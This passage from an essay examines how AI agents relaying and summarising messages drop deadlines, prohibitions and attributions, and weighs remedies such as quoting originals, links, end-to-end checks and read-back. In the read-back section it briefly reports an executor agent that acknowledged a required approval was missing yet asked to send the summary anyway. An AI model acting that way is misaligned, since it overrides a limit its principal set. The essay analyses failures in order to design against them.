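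| Digital signature | Altered text and false authorship | The recipient can detect any change | The relay can't reword what the source signed |

Each experiment used its own measure, so the effects can't be compared, and most of the tasks were synthetic. Restoring a rule, writing a note from the record and checking a signature all require someone to still have the source's original words, which a recipient at the end of a chain usually doesn't.

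### Passing the original along

The simplest way to keep those words available is to send them, or a link to them, with the summary. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends this for systems in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents. Findings reported through the lead agent can change in the retelling, as in a "game of telephone". Instead, a subagent can save its work as a file and send the lead agent a short reference to pass on. The lead agent can still misdescribe the file, but anyone who opens it sees the subagent's original work.

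Anthropic says that passing the lead agent a link to a long output, instead of having it copy the output, improves both fidelity and performance and saves tokens. It gives no measurements for either claim, and recommends the method mainly for structured work such as code, reports and charts. KC and Budathoki's study gives some support, since their Devstral agents solved more tasks with the previous agent's full log than with a summary. But those agents had the log in their prompt, whereas an agent with a link first has to decide to open it.

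A link to a whole file also leaves the reader to find the right passage. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a more precise request, in which a subagent investigating why a PDF is outdated must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one small fix. The orchestrator can check such a report in seconds. Anthropic's system instead adds references at the end, when a separate agent searches the collected documents for a passage that supports each claim in the finished report. That passage may support the claim without being its source.

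Using references means someone has to store the files and decide who may open them. If a file changes after the agent links to it, the reader sees a different text from the one the agent summarised, so the reference should include a checksum of the version the agent used.

The orchestrator's assignments to subagents need similar care. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers now have the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Attaching the user's original request would also let a subagent notice conditions the orchestrator left out.

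### Keeping the source's words apart from the relay's

Unlike links, a message format can show at a glance which words are the relay's own by using separate fields for quotations from the source, the relay's summary and the relay's comments. Software can then fill the quotation field by copying the passages the model chooses, so the model never retypes them.

Chu and Shen used this kind of copying in their experiments. An agent named the facts it wanted to send by their identifiers, and a program copied the values into the message, as in "E017=1". The agents couldn't alter a fact, but they could still leave one out. In one arrangement of the task about matching an order to a product, the agents spoke in turn and shared 64 tokens. The first speaker's prompt included advice to send at most two facts, although all three relevant ones would have fitted into its share. With the larger model, the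 agents left the order's temperature requirement out of 40 of the 60 exchanges. That model judged 53 cases correctly, and in each of the seven it got wrong, a fact it needed was missing. When each agent had 32 tokens and advice to send up to four facts, the larger model judged all 60 cases correctly.

Copying protects the content that is sent, but completeness depends on what the model selects and how much its prompt encourages it to send. A fourth field could list what the relay left out, for example "two paragraphs about last year's contract". The list would add a few words and remind the recipient that the message is a summary.

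A comment field would have shown that "competitive" was the assistant's opinion, not Ines's. But recipients may not make much use of the distinction. Gong and colleagues' receivers followed wrong drafts about as often when the prompt called the draft unverified. Separate fields are probably more useful for checking, because a program can compare the quotation field with the original character by character. A person or a second model only has to review the summary and the comments.

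### Letting the recipient ask first

A relay that has to shorten a message must guess what the recipient will need. Chu and Shen tested whether it helps if the relay sees the recipient's question before writing. One agent held a repair manual that gave a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes. A second agent knew which code had come up, and a third, the reader, had to give the decision for that code. The agents had 64 tokens in total for their messages.

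When the agent holding the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, it could fit seven in its message, and these included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The reader had to guess in the other 71 cases and got 74 of the 100 right overall. When the agent with the manual learned the code first, the reader got all 100 right.

Communication theory predicts this advantage. Someone who doesn't know which of $K$ entries the reader needs must send about $K$ bits to be sure of covering it. If the question comes first, the two messages together need only

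$$\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$$

bits, enough to name the entry and answer yes or no. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of about 64.

But the advantage came partly from a wasteful format, and it vanished when the researchers wrote the manual more compactly. The original format spelled out an identifier for every entry, so the 64-entry manual took 460 tokens. In hexadecimal notation, each digit holds four yes-or-no decisions, so 64 entries need only 16 digits. The manual and the code together then fitted into 28 to 33 tokens, and the reader was right in all 50 cases tested.

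A reader can also misread an original that arrives complete. With a larger manual of 1,024 entries, the complete hexadecimal version fitted into 256 tokens, but the reader got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when the code came first, or when it was allowed much more reasoning.

Asking first shortens the message delivered but takes more computation. In the test with 100 cases, it delivered 28 tokens instead of 61, but took three model calls instead of one and used 12,203 tokens of computation per case instead of 4,680. It also works only if the agent asks. Gemma, a smaller model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 when the program sent whichever entries fitted.

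### Questioning an agent instead of reading a message

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, extend the idea to messages between people. They object to senders using one model to inflate a few points into polished prose and recipients using another to shrink it again. In their alternative, LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), one agent interviews the sender, a second turns the interview into a structured record that the sender can correct, and a third answers the recipient's questions from that record instead of giving them a message to read.

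The researchers built a version for academic papers and tried it on five published ones, with an expert playing the author. The table shows their preliminary results.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording a paper's main contributions | 85–90% accurate |
| Recording detailed methods and statistics | 60–70% accurate |
| Recording the same interview ten times at various temperatures | One stated limitation appeared in 7 of the 10 records |
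| Answering questions that the record covers | 82% accurate |
| Answering questions that the record doesn't cover | Invented an answer 31% of the time |

Rafi and colleagues describe losses such as a reported accuracy of 94.3% becoming "high accuracy" in the record. The third agent also sometimes attributed one paper's findings to another. These figures are rough because the test used 50 questions, and Rafi and colleagues don't say how many of them the record couldn't answer. If it was about a third, the 31% represents around five answers.

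The faults at different stages can also make each other worse. If the record omits a limitation, the third agent can't use the record to answer a question about it and may invent a reply. Rafi and colleagues recommend making the sender confirm the record before anyone can query it, and linking every entry to the statement it came from. Letting the third agent search the interview itself would also avoid the losses in the record, but the agent would have to read more.

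Prohibitions seem a particularly poor fit for this design, because the recipient may not think to ask about them. Colin could ask an agent many questions about the bids without asking whether there was anything he mustn't send. Anyone who reads Ines's message learns about Dana's approval without having to ask.

### Checking at the ends of the chain

If a message passes through five relays, a designer can check it after every hop or only at the end. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, dealt with the same choice in computer networks. Their main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B:

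1. A program on A reads the file from the disk.
2. It hands the file to the network software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Software on B passes the data to the receiving program.
5. That program writes the file to B's disk.

When computer A sends a file to computer B, a disk fault, a programming error or a lost packet can damage the file. A perfect network would prevent only the lost packets. It is better for B to read the stored file back from its disk, compute a checksum and send that to A. If it doesn't match the checksum of the original, A sends the file again. The transfer needs this final check however reliable the network is, so checks inside the network can only make it faster by reducing the number of retries.

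Saltzer and colleagues describe a group of networks at M.I.T. that checked every packet as it travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that these checks made the whole journey safe. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no checksum protected it. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printouts.

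AI relays have the same gap. A secure connection protects a message between two agents, but most of the damage occurs inside an agent, while it rewrites the message. Comparing each message only with the one before it can also miss errors. In Zeng's chains, the later relays copied the wrong name accurately, so no comparison after the error would have revealed it.

A small calculation shows how much a check against the original can achieve. Suppose that each of five relays has a 5% chance of dropping a certain rule, that a checker overlooks one loss in ten, and that the system repairs every loss it finds. The chance that the rule is missing at the end is

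$$1-(1-0.05\times 0.1)^5 \approx 2.5\% \quad \text{with a check after every hop},$$

$$0.1\times(1-0.95^5) \approx 2.3\% \quad \text{with a single check at the end}.$$

With these invented numbers, one check does as well as five, but it finds the loss late. In about a fifth of cases, the system would have to repeat or repair work that later agents had based on the incomplete message.

Saltzer and colleagues accept early checks for the same practical reason. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and the sender repeats the whole file after any loss, a file of 100 packets needs 2.7 attempts on average ($1/0.99^{100}$), and a file of 1,000 packets needs about 23,000. Early checks can avoid many of these repeats, but the final check is still necessary.

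The method is harder to apply to a summary, because a checksum can't show that two differently worded texts mean the same thing. A person or a model has to check whether each of the original's rules, figures and attributed opinions appears in the final version. That takes time, and the checker can make mistakes.

Lecture notes from UT Austin (2025) quote Saltzer and colleagues' warning that the argument is a guideline and that designers must identify the end points carefully. A receipt from Colin's inbox confirms only that the network delivered the message. Even confirmation from Colin's assistant doesn't show that Colin understood it. Saltzer and colleagues say the useful acknowledgement is "I did it" or "I didn't", which can come only from whoever was supposed to act.

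### Read-back

Ines can find out what Colin understood before he acts by using read-back, in which the recipient restates a message and the source confirms or corrects it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes the rule for US hospital staff who are given orders by telephone. They must write down the whole order, read it back, and get confirmation from the person who gave it.

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back in three health care organisations. Laboratory staff telephoned critical test results and asked the people receiving them to repeat them. In 822 calls, read-back revealed 29 errors (3.5%), which the staff then corrected. It took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found. That seems well worth the time where a misheard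 number could harm a patient, though the study didn't measure how many injuries read-back prevented.

Read-back fails if the source doesn't listen to it. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies of pilots repeating instructions back to air traffic controllers. In the control tower studies, at most 1% of read-backs contained an error, but controllers failed to correct 40% of those errors. A later study of controllers who handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports found errors in 6% of read-backs, and controllers failed to correct 92% of those errors. It used different methods, which may explain much of the gap.

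Chen and colleagues set out to develop software that would also listen and alert the controller to a mismatch. This is difficult because most read-backs differ from the instruction in some harmless way. In one exchange at Kennedy airport in New York, a pilot left out the direction of a turn and the controller let it pass, possibly because only one direction made sense. Any software that compares messages has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. People also find it hard to choose what to read back. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 hospital staff, lists this as one of the greatest challenges in training.

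These results come from people on telephones and radios, and AI agents may behave differently. An agent can repeat a rule correctly and still break it, as the executor did when it acknowledged that an approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. A read-back should therefore state what the recipient is going to do, and it should go directly to the source. If Colin replies, "I'll send the summary today and check with Dana tomorrow", and Ines's assistant reports this as "Colin is on it", Ines can't correct his mistake.

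### Ines's message again

With these designs, Colin might receive the following:

> From Ines, word for word: "I need your comparison of the three bids by noon on Thursday. Do not send the vendor summary until Dana in security approves it."
>
> Summary by her assistant: Brightwell's quote is $48,200 for the year. Ines thinks Brightwell may be a bit weak on support, but she has only seen two cases. Karim in finance told her they were slow in March but fixed it.
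>
> Assistant's comments: none.
>
> [Link to Ines's full message]

Software copies the quoted lines, and the assistant's prompt includes an instruction to keep figures and names exact. Before Colin's email program sends the vendor summary, it checks whether Dana has approved that exact file. Colin also answers Ines directly: "You'll have the comparison by noon on Thursday. I'll hold the vendor summary until Dana approves it."

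| Failure in the first version | What works against it now | How it could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline lost its hour | Software copies Ines's sentence | The assistant doesn't choose that sentence, and Ines overlooks the gap in Colin's reply |
| The prohibition became advice | Copying, Colin's reply and the approval lookup | The approval record is wrong, or Colin sends the file by another route |
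| The price became "around $48,000" | The instruction to keep figures exact | A weak model ignores the instruction |
| The assistant called the price "competitive" | A separate field for comments | The assistant puts its opinion in the summary |
| A tentative doubt became a firm concern | The link to Ines's own words | Colin doesn't open the link |
| Karim's remark lost its point and his name | The same link | The same |

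The prohibition is the best protected, because the lookup works even if every message about it is wrong. The opinions are the least protected, because Colin doesn't have to compare the summary with the original.

Some problems remain whatever the relay design. If Ines misread the quote, a faithful relay still gives Colin the wrong price. If Dana approves the vendor summary without reading it, the summary still passes the lookup. If the assistant consistently describes small vendors a little less favourably than its users do, only a comparison of many messages would show it.

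### Whether carrying the original defeats the purpose

Ines wrote 62 words and the assistant's first version had 43, but the redesigned one is about as long as the original, even without its labels. The assistant should simply have forwarded a message this short. Summaries are worth making when the source is a long email thread or a day's work by an agent, but the main objection to these designs is also stronger in those cases. People ask for a summary because they don't want to read the original, so sending the original too seems to hand the work back to them.

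A link doesn't do this unless the recipient opens it. Take KC and Budathoki's figures, roughly 87,000 characters for a full log and 10,000 for a note. If an agent reads the note and then opens the log in a share $q$ of cases, it reads less on average than an agent that always gets the log as long as

$$10{,}000 + 87{,}000\,q < 87{,}000, \qquad q < 88\%.$$

This counts only the reading. Over a whole job, a summary can still be the more expensive choice, as it was for Devstral.

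The harder part of the objection is that recipients don't know when to open the link. Nothing in "It would be good to have Dana in security look over the vendor summary" suggests that Ines wrote something stricter. And the Reuters Institute's survey of chatbot users found that people seldom look. A link helps someone who already has doubts or is investigating afterwards, but it offers little protection against an omission that nobody suspects.

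For that reason, a relay should quote the sentences that bind the recipient and summarise only the rest. Ines's prohibition is 12 words long, and even a long thread probably contains only a few such sentences. The relay might fail to recognise one, so having the source mark them would be safer. Marking them takes Ines a few seconds, and she knows better than her assistant which sentences Colin must not miss.

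Some originals contain things the recipient shouldn't see, such as another bidder's confidential prices, a colleague's medical details, or a line from Ines asking her assistant not to mention the two cases yet. The assistant then has to withhold the full text, so Colin can't check the summary against it. Ines can still check it if the assistant shows her the summary before sending it.
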